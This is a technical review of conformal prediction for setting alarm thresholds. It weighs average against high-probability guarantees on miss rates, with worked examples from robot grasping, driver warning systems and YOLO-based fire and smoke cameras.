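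Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, tabulates how far the true rate can exceed the average target. With 100 calibration cases and an average target of 5%, the true rate is at most 8.9% in 95% of calibration sets and at most 11.2% in 99% of them. The limit that holds in 95% of sets falls to 6.2% with 1,000 cases and 5.4% with 10,000. A threshold with an average guarantee of 5% therefore also has a high-probability guarantee with a looser limit. An operator could reasonably ask for both the average and the high-probability limit. Hulsman traces the mathematics to work on *tolerance limits* that Wilks published in 1941.

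Hulsman also converts in the opposite direction, from a high-probability guarantee to a limit on the average miss rate. If ε and δ are both 5%, the high-probability guarantee alone ensures only that the average miss rate is at most 9.75%, because the 5% of bad thresholds might miss every failure. When the threshold is a ranked calibration score, the average is far lower, as the 1.98% in the table shows.

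*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor with a conformal limit on false alarms that the measured rates did not exactly satisfy. The paper's explanation is that the guarantee holds on average over thousands of calibration sets, while the computing budget allowed only a few repetitions. A warehouse that calibrates once relies on a single calibration set, so its own rate may not satisfy the limit either.

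### 19, 59 or 600 failures

Luo and colleagues conclude that 30 dangerous cases are enough to tune a system to a provable 5% miss rate. They also observe that catching 30 out of 30 does not prove a miss rate below 5%. Both claims hold because the guarantee limits the average miss rate over possible sets of 30 cases, rather than the miss rate of any one threshold. If the threshold is the lowest of the 30 scores, the miss rate averages 1/31, or 3.2%, but there is still a 21% chance that it exceeds 5%.

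They also compare how much data the two kinds of guarantee need. For the high-probability kind they use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average can be from the true one. It says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true miss rate} \le \text{observed miss rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Even if the system misses none of the n failures, the square root must not exceed ε, which requires n ≥ log(1/δ)/(2ε²). With ε and δ both at 5%, this means at least 600 failures. Luo and colleagues conclude that the number of failures needed is proportional to 1/ε² for a high-probability guarantee and to 1/ε for the conformal guarantee.

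The exact binomial rule gives a different picture.

| Target miss rate | Average guarantee | High probability, exact rule | High probability, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |

(δ is 5% in both high-probability columns.)

At a 5% target, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 32 times as many failures as the average guarantee. A factor of about three comes from the stronger guarantee, and the remaining factor of ten comes from the loose bound. The exact minimum number of failures grows in proportion to 1/ε, as the conformal minimum does. Hoeffding's bound is loose here because it doesn't account for how little observed error rates vary from sample to sample when the true rate is near zero. Luo and colleagues call it the tightest possible up to constants, which is fair for rates near one half, where observed rates vary most.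 If the threshold catches all 600 of 600 failures, the exact calculation shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.5%, while Hoeffding's inequality certifies only 5%. The exact calculation would still certify 5% if the threshold missed about 20 of the 600.

The average guarantee with 19 failures and the high-probability guarantee with 59 both set the threshold at the lowest unsafe score. With 19 failures, the miss rate averages 5%, with a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. The lowest of 59 scores tends to be lower, so the miss rate averages 1.7% and has a less than 5% chance of exceeding 5%. With the normal distributions from the example, the false alarm rate rises from about 36% to 55%. An operator with 59 failures who needs only the average guarantee can raise the threshold to the third-lowest score, which returns the false alarm rate to about 36%.

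The average guarantee is more efficient once data are more plentiful. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the gap between its average error and the target shrinks as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for high-probability methods. In the example, the exact high-probability rule gives average miss rates of 2.0%, 3.9% and 4.6% with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 failures, so the gap to 5% shrinks roughly threefold each time the data grow tenfold. The conformal rule already averages 4.95% with 100 failures. But the high-probability rule's larger gap also protects the operator against an unlucky calibration set, so it is wasteful only if they don't need that protection.

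### With fewer than 19 failures

Proposition 2 in the paper by Luo and colleagues gives the price of having too few unsafe cases. With T of them, a system that guarantees an average miss rate of ε must have a false alarm rate of at least

$$1-(1+T)\,\varepsilon.$$

The chemical plant from the first example had four unsafe shifts. If it used all four for calibration and wanted to miss 5% of unsafe shifts on average, its false alarm rate would be at least 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%.

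The reason is that a ranking of five scores cannot give a probability as small as 5%. A threshold at the lowest of the four scores misses a new unsafe shift 20% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the plant would have to use the threshold on a random quarter of its shifts and raise an alert on the rest regardless of their scores. Those alerts alone give the 75%. On the remaining quarter, the threshold of 58 has a false alarm rate of about 33%, which would bring the total to about 83%. This rule is impractical, but any other rule that relies on the ranking faces the same limit.

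The lower bound on the false alarm rate is 50% with nine unsafe cases and falls to zero with 19, after which the proposition no longer restricts the rate. Luo and colleagues find that about 1.5/ε − 1 unsafe cases (roughly 30 for a 5% target), a small margin above the minimum, are enough in practice for a low false alarm rate.

Their proof covers rules that use only the ordering of the scores, and they conjecture that the limit applies to all rules that work for any distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming normal distributions.

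### The grasping experiment

Luo and colleagues tested the method on DexNet 4.0, a data set of synthetic objects that a robot tries to pick up with a two-fingered gripper. They randomly split pick attempts not used to train the network into two halves, one for calibration and one for testing. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

| Target miss rate | Observed misses | False alarms |
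|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |

To choose between these two rows, an operator has to weigh missed failures against false alarms, which the guarantee does not do. If one grasp in five fails, then out of 1,000 grasps the 5% target leaves 10 failures without an alert and causes 88 false alarms, while the 10% target leaves 20 and causes 32. The stricter target therefore avoids 10 missed failures but adds 56 false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed failure is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The best point on a ROC curve depends on the same comparison.

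The researchers then deliberately worsened the score by mixing the network's prediction with random noise. They gave the noise a quarter of the weight, then half, and finally all of it. The miss rate stayed within its limit each time, but the false alarm rate rose with the share of noise, reaching 90% to 95% with pure noise.

Those last figures are expected because noise has the same distribution before good and bad grasps. A threshold that misses 5% of the failures therefore raises no alarm before 5% of the successes and false alarms before the other 95%. With a 10% target, the false alarm rate is 90%. An operator cannot tell a good network from a random number generator by checking only that the miss rate meets its target, and has to check the false alarm rate as well.

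The experiment is good evidence that the rule works as proved, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in a warehouse. Averaging over 100 splits tests the average guarantee directly but doesn't show how often a single threshold's miss rate exceeded the 5% limit. Random splitting also makes the calibration and test grasps exchangeable by design. In a warehouse, the robot's gripper wears out and customers order new products, and the experiment doesn't show how these changes would affect the miss rate.

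### New kinds of failure

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, studied such a change with a simulated four-rotor drone. Their system raises an alert when the drone's state is close to states in which earlier flights became unsafe. They calibrated it on 25 crashes with a target miss rate of 5%, then changed where the flights started, which affected the obstacles the drone tended to hit. As long as the 25 crashes included both kinds of collision, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near 5% regardless of the mix of collisions in later flights. When one kind was absent from the calibration data, the miss rate rose as that kind became more common.

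If a fifth of the robot arm's future failures are of a new kind that the network scores as safe, the system misses all of those and 5% of the rest, or 24% of all failures. More calibration data of the old kind would not help.

Feldman and colleagues also prove that when alerts are based on the nearest recorded failure, the same cases can be used for both training and calibration, which are usually kept separate. All 25 crashes can then be used for calibration, so the lowest target false negative rate the guarantee can support is 1/26, or 3.8%. For comparison, they trained a random forest on 15 of the crashes and calibrated it on the other ten, which raised the lowest possible target to 1/11, or 9.1%. The two methods had similar false alarm rates at the same target when safe and unsafe cases had equal total weight in the forest's training.

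The drone's system checks for danger many times during a flight, but the guarantee covers the whole flight. A flight counts as a miss only if the system gave no alert at any moment, including the moment the flight became unsafe. Conformal calibration already limits the chance of no alert at that last moment, so the earlier checks can only reduce misses. But they also give a safe flight more chances to set off a false alarm.

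Many robot developers have too few recorded failures even for this, so they calibrate on successful runs instead. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs for each task and sets the threshold at their highest score, for a target false alarm rate of 5%. This is the 19-case rule applied to safe cases instead of unsafe ones. It limits false alarms to 5% on average, again with a 38% chance that the true rate is higher, but does not limit missed failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) takes a similar approach for two-armed robots and warns that sensor drift and worn hardware can undermine even the limit on false alarms. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the small-sample correction, which replaces n with n + 1, and so calls its false alarm level approximate.

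*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* argues for limiting false alarms first because nobody can use a system that raises them constantly. It also states that without failure data, or assumptions about what failures look like, no calibration can guarantee that the monitor will detect failures.

Limiting both errors with high probability takes even more data. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which covers robots that act on camera images and written instructions, tried to certify an early detection rate and a false alarm rate together. On the real robot, each run had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration, and every combination of targets could be certified in fewer than half of the runs. Even if none of 14 successes sets off an alert, the exact binomial calculation can show only that the false alarm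 rate is below about 19%, with 95% confidence.

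## Driver warnings: one driver, a whole fleet and correlated failures

Most drivers will never be in more than one serious collision, while a company with thousands of cars has to expect many. Luo and colleagues argue that an average guarantee on missed dangers therefore suits a driver better than a fleet operator. They tested their conformal rule, the one they used for robot grasping, on recordings of real traffic.

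### The driving experiment

The system warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. It uses *Trajectron++* (2020), a model that forecasts the paths of several interacting road users and allows only movements they could physically make. The alert score depends on how close the predicted path comes to the car, and the path the road user later takes shows whether the danger was real. To measure closeness, Luo and colleagues divide distances along the direction of travel by the car's speed and sideways distances by one metre, about half a car's width. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle 30 metres ahead and one 3 metres to the side count as equally close.

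The recordings come from two public data sets. nuScenes has 952 usable scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft set has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds from Palo Alto. The researchers picked one trajectory at random from each scene. This left 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration on nuScenes and about 50 on Lyft. They shuffled the cases into calibration and test sets 100 times and averaged the results.

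The average miss rate stayed within the proven limit on both data sets, and within one or two percentage points of the target. The false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%, compared with 11% for robot grasping at a 5% target.

These false alarm figures are less impressive than they look. The nuScenes calibration set has only 105 scenes, so roughly half to two thirds of its cases counted as unsafe, far more than the share of traffic encounters that nearly end in a crash. The rate also applies to one trajectory at a time. *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 79 detected road users per frame in Lyft's recordings. If each had a 0.5% chance of causing a false alarm, checking all of them once would produce about 0.4 false alarms on average.

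### When danger becomes more or less common

The conformal threshold depends only on the unsafe cases. Deleting safe cases from the nuScenes calibration data to make danger look more common barely changed the results. A company can therefore deliberately collect dangerous situations without matching how often they occur on the road.

A threshold chosen by weighing misses against false alarms does depend on that frequency, which is part of the formula for the ROC curve's slope at the best threshold. The table applies this formula to the normal distributions from the earlier examples, treating a miss as being as bad as 50 false alarms. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) gives the form used here, which is for smooth curves.

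| Share of cases that are unsafe | Misses, cheapest threshold | False alarms, cheapest threshold | Misses, fixed 5% target | False alarms, fixed 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38% | 5% | 5% | 36% |
| 2% | 16% | 16% | 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 3% | 44% | 5% | 36% |

If half the cases in the collected data were unsafe and the company used that share in the cost formula, it would get a threshold with an 83% false alarm rate. The fixed target avoids this mistake, but when 0.5% of cases are unsafe, its total cost is about 2.7 times that of the lowest-cost threshold.

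The guarantee still holds when unsafe cases become more or less common, but only if the mix of unsafe cases stays the same. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) states this condition for any method that calibrates each class separately. Rain might violate the condition by making unsafe cases both more common and harder to predict. If the system misses 5% of unsafe cases in dry weather and 15% in rain, its overall miss rate rises from 6% to 10% when rain's share of unsafe cases grows from a tenth to a half.

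*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if the data can change in any way, no method can recover every class's threshold without new labels. Luo and colleagues suggest recalibrating after a change, which takes only about 50 new unsafe cases. Their goals for future work include a guarantee that holds whether or not it is raining. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) found only one conformal method aimed at bad driving conditions, and that method's coverage figures pool all conditions.

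### One driver and a whole fleet

With 50 unsafe calibration cases and a 6% target, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the third-lowest score, and the miss rate averages 3/51, or 5.9%. For a driver who will face one dangerous situation, this is the chance of getting no warning, whether or not misses in other cars are related.

A fleet operator installs the same threshold in every car, so an unlucky calibration set affects all of them. The chance that the whole fleet misses more than 10% of dangerous situations is

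$$P(\text{Binomial}(50,\,0.1)\le 2)\approx 11\%.$$

Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 dangerous situations a year. The expected number of misses is 59, with a standard deviation of about 33. If each situation involved a different car with its own 50 calibration cases, the expected number would still be 59, but the standard deviation would be about 7.

Luo and colleagues attribute correlated failures to correlated test data, which they say no warning system can avoid. However, Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, points out that misses are dependent even when the data are independent, because the same threshold applies to every future case. By his formula, one miss raises the chance of missing the next dangerous situation from 5.9% to 7.7% (4/52), because the miss is evidence that the threshold is too high.

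The operator can reduce this risk with the same 50 cases by choosing a lower rank. The false alarm rates below again come from the two normal distributions.

| Rank | Average miss rate | Chance that the fleet's rate exceeds 6% | Chance that it exceeds 10% | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% | 42% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 19% | 3.4% | 41% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 52% |

Using the lowest score as the threshold gives a high-probability guarantee that the false negative rate is at most 6%, at δ = 5%. So fifty cases are enough for either kind of guarantee at this target, though more would help. Marques calculates that with 1,806 calibration cases, the true rate has a 95% probability of being within one percentage point of a 5% target.

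The argument for high-probability guarantees also applies to a single car. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses such a guarantee for one car's cruise control because the calibration set stays fixed while the car drives. The paper's correction has the same form as Hoeffding's bound, so 50 cases would be too few for a 6% target at δ = 5%.

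Using more data or a lower rank does not remove failures with a common cause. If the forecasting model fails in snow, many cars may miss dangers in the same storm. If dangers were equally common every day, a guarantee that the average miss rate is at most 6% would even allow a system that misses every danger on six days out of 100 and none on the rest. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that simultaneous failures matter more to a fleet operator and suggest insurance as one remedy.

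### Do failures occur together?

Luo and colleagues report that failures are not highly correlated in real driving data. Their evidence is the variance of the test miss rate over the 100 random splits of the Lyft data. All the variances were below 0.003, which they take to mean that the rates cluster around the target.

Variances are in squared units, so small values can be misleading. The table converts the variances to standard deviations and compares them with what Marques's formula predicts for 50 unsafe calibration cases and 50 unsafe test cases.

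| Target miss rate | Reported variance | Standard deviation, percentage points | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00096 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 4% | 0.0019 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 6% | 0.0014 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 8% | 0.0023 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 0.0024 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

At a 2% target, the standard deviation is larger than the target. The threshold is the lowest of about 50 calibration scores, and in about half of all splits no test case scores lower, so the system misses nothing. In other splits, its miss rate is several times the target.

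The reported values roughly match the prediction, given that 50 is an approximate count and 100 splits give a noisy estimate. They would match it even if the failures in the data were strongly correlated, because without ties, the distribution of misses over random splits is the same for any set of scores. If all the hard cases came from one foggy morning, shuffling would still divide them randomly between the calibration and test sets, and the number of misses would depend only on how the ranks fell. The variances therefore reflect the sizes of the two sets and are not evidence of whether failures occur together on the road.

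The researchers also removed the most obvious source of correlation by taking only one trajectory from each scene. A car in service meets all the road users in a scene, and it may miss several of them together if the same truck hides them or the same junction confuses them. Luo and colleagues correctly note that each case taken alone can still be exchangeable with the calibration data. That protects the average miss rate but does not limit how many misses occur in one scene.

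Different scenes may not be independent either. *nuScenes* (2019) describes 1,000 interesting scenes selected by hand from 84 driving logs, about 12 per log. Lyft's recordings come from 20 vehicles on one 6.8-mile route, always in daytime. Houston and colleagues kept each vehicle's recordings together when they split the data. Shuffling all the scenes instead can put the same vehicle in both calibration and test data. A better test of correlation would calibrate on some vehicles or months, test on others, and compare the spread of miss rates with the spread under random shuffling.

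### Calibrating with related cases

Taking one case per scene prevents near-identical cases from being counted as independent. Suppose a company collects 50 unsafe cases from ten drives, five from each, and the five have nearly identical scores. The threshold, set at the third-lowest score, then comes from the lowest-scoring drive, so it is effectively the lowest of ten scores. By the formula for repeated cases in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, the miss rate on a new drive averages 1/11, or 9.1%, instead of the 5.9% expected with 50 independent cases. The chance that it exceeds 10% is 35% instead of 11%.

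Real cases from the same drive are usually less alike than this. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that in large samples with groups of m cases, grouping multiplies the variance of the true error rate by

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Here ρ is the correlation between one case falling below the threshold and another case from the same group doing so. With five cases per drive and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so 50 cases give about as much precision as 23 independent ones. Noonan warns against using the correlation between scores instead, and constructs an example where that correlation is zero but grouping still raises the variance by 44%. The formula describes only the spread, so it cannot restore the average guarantee.

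Sampling one trajectory per scene gives crowded scenes too little weight. Suppose that half of all scenes are crowded, with ten times as many road users as the quiet ones and the same share of unsafe cases. If the system misses 2% of dangers in quiet scenes and 8% in crowded ones, the sampled miss rate is 5%, but the rate over all dangers is about 7.5%. The guarantee in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) likewise covers one new case from a new group.

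Sampling this way also discards most of the data. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) proposes drawing one case per group many times and averaging the results. The outcome then depends less on any one random draw, but the proven error limit doubles, so a setting of 5% guarantees only an error rate of at most 10%.

The scope of a miss-rate guarantee depends on what counts as one case. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) calibrated a monitor for test pilots on 50 simulated flights that became unsafe, taking one observation from each, a quarter of a second before the failure. Over ten such data sets, each tested on 500 flights, the average miss rate stayed below its limit. Each simulated flight used an aircraft with different, randomly chosen handling properties. Those properties and the pilot's inputs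 determine the whole simulated flight, so if the monitor misses a danger on one aircraft, it will miss it again every time the pilot repeats the manoeuvre. The guarantee therefore covers a new aircraft but doesn't extend to a series of flights in the same one.

Warnings can work badly when a system treats successive moments as separate cases. *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring* (Kotla, 2026) tested a detector for signs that a car was about to lose grip, using data from 19 drivers in the 2023 Italian Grand Prix. The detector flagged 15% of all moments but predicted none of the 14 recorded incidents. Prediction errors were correlated over time for every driver, which violates the assumption of exchangeability. A simpler rule, set to flag 5% of moments, flagged 23%.

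Correlation may not be the main reason for these failures. Kotla fitted and calibrated each driver's model on the same half of the race, so the threshold was probably too low. All 14 incidents were laps deleted for exceeding track limits, which a car can do without losing grip. Kotla also set the threshold from errors in general, not from the moments before incidents, so it would not have limited missed incidents even if the data had been exchangeable.

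## Fire and smoke cameras: fixed thresholds against calibrated ones

Many developers of fire and smoke cameras keep the detection software's default alert threshold or pick a round number such as 0.5, without using an ROC curve or a guarantee on the false negative rate. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) measures how many fires two public detectors miss at such fixed thresholds. It also compares these thresholds with ones set by the conformal rule that Luo and colleagues applied to robot grasping.

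### Default thresholds

Both detectors belong to the YOLO family of neural networks, which draw boxes around objects in an image and give each box a confidence score from 0 to 1. According to the glossary entry *Confidence* by Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO versions, its recent software keeps only boxes that score above 0.25 by default. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection* (Joshi, William and Joshi, 2025) used 0.5 for fire and smoke because that value is common in object detection. Neither threshold is based on how harmful it is to miss a fire.

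Developers can publish good results without choosing a threshold. The usual benchmark for detectors, mean average precision, summarises performance over a range of thresholds, so whoever installs the system still has to pick one (*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, 2025). A detector's confidence scores are also hard to interpret. Ultralytics warns that a score of 0.9 is a usable probability only if about 90% of the boxes with that score are correct, and that modern networks tend to be overconfident.

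### The same threshold on two detectors

Sandireddy used D-Fire, a public collection of 21,527 images from the research group GAIA. The two detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, had learned from its training images, so the study used only the 4,306 test images. A fire alarm needs one decision per image, while a detector may draw many boxes or none. Sandireddy compared three rules for turning the boxes into one alert score:

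- *Max* takes the highest confidence of any box.
- *Noisy-OR* lets weak boxes add up. It multiplies together one minus the confidence for each of the three most confident boxes, and subtracts the product from one. Three boxes at 0.3 give 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66.
- *Area-gated* takes the highest confidence among boxes that cover at least 0.1% of the image, which is about 20 by 20 pixels in an image of 640 by 640.

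An image without a qualifying box scores 0. The unsafe cases are the images with fire or smoke.

| Detector | Rule | Misses at 0.25 | False alarms at 0.25 | Misses at 0.5 | False alarms at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | Max | 4.3% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| YOLOv8n | Noisy-OR | 2.8% | 3.2% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| YOLOv8n | Area-gated | 5.8% | 2.3% | 18.5% | 0.6% |
| YOLOv5s | Max | 2.3% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
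| YOLOv5s | Noisy-OR | 1.3% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| YOLOv5s | Area-gated | 4.1% | 2.5% | 9.9% | 0.7% |

With the max rule and a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%, although their areas under the ROC curve were nearly the same (0.993 and 0.995). Halving all of a detector's scores would not change its area, because the scores would stay in the same order, but no image could then score above 0.5.

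### Calibrated thresholds and their price

Sandireddy split the test images at random into two halves, set the threshold using the fire and smoke images in one half, and measured the miss and false alarm rates on the other. He repeated this 200 times for each combination of detector, rule and target. In all 18 combinations, the average miss rate was at or just below the target. For a 5% target with the max rule, the median threshold was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s, so no single value would suit both. The false alarm rates were as follows.

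| Detector | Rule | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | Max | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv8n | Noisy-OR | 1.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv8n | Area-gated | 1.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| YOLOv5s | Max | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| YOLOv5s | Noisy-OR | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv5s | Area-gated | 0.8% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how many images the system checks. *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026) reports that ALERTCalifornia, a network of nearly 1,300 cameras, processes more than 7 million images a day. Even the lowest false alarm rate at the 5% target, 1.2%, would mean about 84,000 false alarms a day. The real number would probably be lower, because many of D-Fire's images without fire show scenes that look like fire, and ALERTCalifornia also compares camera angles before it sends an alert. But people still check the alerts, and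 *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) cites a RAND researcher who said that false alarms take up time and attention.

Each further reduction in misses also adds more false alarms per additional fire or smoke image caught. If one image in 1,000 shows fire or smoke, lowering the target miss rate from 10% to 5% with YOLOv5s and noisy-OR, the best combination in the table, adds about 140 false alarms for each additional fire or smoke image caught. Lowering it from 5% to 1% adds about 1,400.

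### Would a ROC curve have done as well?

The study does not test careful ROC tuning, but the likely result is easy to estimate. If the test set has the same mix of images as D-Fire as a whole, each half contains about 1,170 images with fire or smoke. Reading a 5% miss rate off the ROC curve of one half would give the 59th-lowest of their scores, and the conformal rule gives the 58th-lowest. The expected miss rates are 5.04% and 4.96%. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is about 51% with the ROC threshold and 46% with the conformal one. (The high-probability rule, which Sandireddy leaves to future work, would reduce this chance to 5% by aiming for an average of about 4%.)

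So nearly all of the improvement over a threshold of 0.5 comes from using labelled images to set the threshold, and very little from the guarantee. The other default, 0.25, happened to be close to the calibrated value for YOLOv8n. On YOLOv5s it caused about twice as many false alarms as the calibrated threshold but missed half as many fires, which some operators would prefer. But an operator without labelled images could not have known either result.

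Meeting the target in all 18 combinations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the combinations share the same images and random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable by design, as in the grasping and driving experiments. Sandireddy noticed that two of the missed images were near-duplicates, and fixed cameras produce many such images. A typical fire in *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (2021), a collection from mountain-top cameras, has 81 images taken about a minute apart. *A Multi-Stage Computer Vision Framework for Real-Time Fire Detection* keeps frames from one sequence together when it splits data, because near-identical frames on both sides of the split make results look better than they are.

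A new site could lower performance as well. In *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection* (2026), most fire classifiers had an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, above 92% on images from their own data set. On a different data set, the highest score was 86.4%. Neither a threshold calibrated on D-Fire nor one read off D-Fire's ROC curve has a guarantee on a hillside in another country.

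### Fires that no threshold can recover

False alarms rise sharply at the 1% target partly because the detectors draw no box on some fire and smoke images. Sandireddy shows the four images that YOLOv8n scored lowest, and all four scored 0, even though the study kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.001. Only a threshold of 0 catches such an image, and at that threshold every image triggers an alert.

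Images with no box count toward the permitted misses. With 1,170 calibration images and a 1% target, the threshold is the 11th-lowest score, which allows ten misses. If five images have no box, only five misses remain for all the others, and the threshold must drop low enough to catch detections with very low scores. A 5% target allows 57 misses, so the same five images have little effect.

The area-gated rule makes this worse because it also gives a score of 0 to images whose only boxes are tiny, such as images of a distant fire. If 11 images in the calibration half score 0, the threshold becomes 0 and every image triggers an alarm. The table's false alarm rates are averages over 200 splits, so if this happened in one split out of ten, those splits alone would contribute 10 percentage points of the roughly 20% false alarm rate at the 1% target.

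Some of the lowest-scoring images show a tiny fire on the horizon or a faint plume in haze. Others have doubtful labels, such as one in which annotators marked a white plume from a power plant's cooling towers as smoke. The detector may have been right to score that image low, but the image still lowers the threshold, just as a peaceful year wrongly labelled as the onset of a mass killing would.

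The problem can be much larger in other data. In the road images of *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a larger YOLO detector missed 11–18% of the objects even at a confidence threshold of 0.001, so no threshold could keep its miss rate below 10%.

Extra information can recover some of these cases. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models on camera frames from 17 fires, and they recognised only 51–64% of the frames with smoke. When given a reference frame for comparison, they recognised 55–74%, but four of the six also raised more false alarms.

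GovTech's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* reports that ALERTCalifornia's cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in the state fire agency's area in 2024, or 22%. The other 78% includes fires out of the cameras' view, such as those at the bottom of a canyon, so it is not a miss rate in Sandireddy's sense. A guarantee calibrated on labelled images covers only fires that a camera photographed and an annotator noticed.

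### Smoke-only images

At the 5% target with the max rule, YOLOv8n detected only 91.8% and YOLOv5s only 91.4% of the images that showed smoke without fire. Both detectors still met the overall target because they did much better on the rest.

| Image shows | Share of fire and smoke images | Missed by YOLOv8n | Missed by YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire only | 10% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Smoke only | 50% | 8.2% | 8.6% |
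| Both | 40% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The shares come from GAIA's counts for the whole of D-Fire. For YOLOv8n, the weighted average is

$$0.10\times 4.6\% + 0.50\times 8.2\% + 0.40\times 0.4\% \approx 4.7\%,$$

which is close to the 4.8% that Sandireddy measured. Smoke-only images account for almost nine in ten of the misses, but the detector almost never misses an image with both fire and smoke, and those images bring the average down. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early-warning camera may see a less favourable mix. If 90% of its fire and smoke images showed only smoke and the rest were evenly divided, the overall miss rate would be 7.6%.

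The benchmark figures for individual boxes would not have revealed this problem, because on that measure both detectors were worse at fire than at smoke. The results probably differ because a detector has several chances to raise the alarm when an image contains fire. D-Fire's images with fire contain 2.5 fire boxes on average, and four fifths of these images also contain smoke. Images with smoke contain only 1.1 smoke boxes on average.

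### A separate threshold for each group

Sandireddy plans to calibrate each category separately. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calls this *Mondrian* conformal prediction, and it gives every group its own average guarantee. Each group needs at least 19 calibration cases of its own for a 5% target, or 99 for a 1% target. Half of the D-Fire test set should contain about 590 smoke-only images but only about 116 fire-only images. At a 1% target, the lowest score among those 116 images would set the fire-only threshold. Separate 5% thresholds for 1,300 cameras would require at least 24,700 images of fire or smoke, more than twice as many as D-Fire contains.

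Small groups also make the threshold coarser. The smallest group in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) has 32 cases, so its average miss rate can only be a multiple of 1/33. A 5% target therefore becomes 3% in practice, which causes extra false alarms.

The fire categories pose a further difficulty because an image's category, such as smoke only, is not known before detection. The textbook's method compares a new case with each possible group in turn. For a fire alarm with a single score, this means raising an alert if the score reaches any group's threshold, so the lowest threshold, almost certainly the smoke-only one, applies to every image.

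Sandireddy's figures give a rough estimate of the false alarm rate each model would have if it missed 5% of smoke-only images. YOLOv5s would miss about 3% of all fire and smoke images, so its false alarm rate would be between the 1.4% it had at a 4.9% miss rate and the 2.9% it had at 2.3%. For YOLOv8n, the same reasoning gives a wider range, from 2.4% to 9.2%, with the true value probably near the lower end.

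Separate thresholds produce far more false alarms when the score is poor in one group. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* set a 20% limit on missed objects. In fog, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects, while separate thresholds kept every weather group below 20% with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On another set of road images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Separate thresholds also require the system to know the weather, and attempts to recognise fog from the camera image alone failed.

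*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) proposes a compromise for groups with too little data. The method keeps one threshold but limits a weighted average of the groups' error rates, in which rare groups count for more than their share of the data. This would not help with smoke, because smoke-only images are the largest of the three D-Fire categories and would lose weight. With equal weights, YOLOv8n's average miss rate would be 4.4%, even lower than before.

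Finer groups can never cover every difference between images. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) notes that a guarantee for each case is impossible without assumptions about the data. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) instead varies the threshold with the content of the image, so no one has to define groups in advance. The method was tested on outlining fires in photographs and growths in images of the gut. On the gut images, it tended to set lower thresholds where the model found less of the growth.

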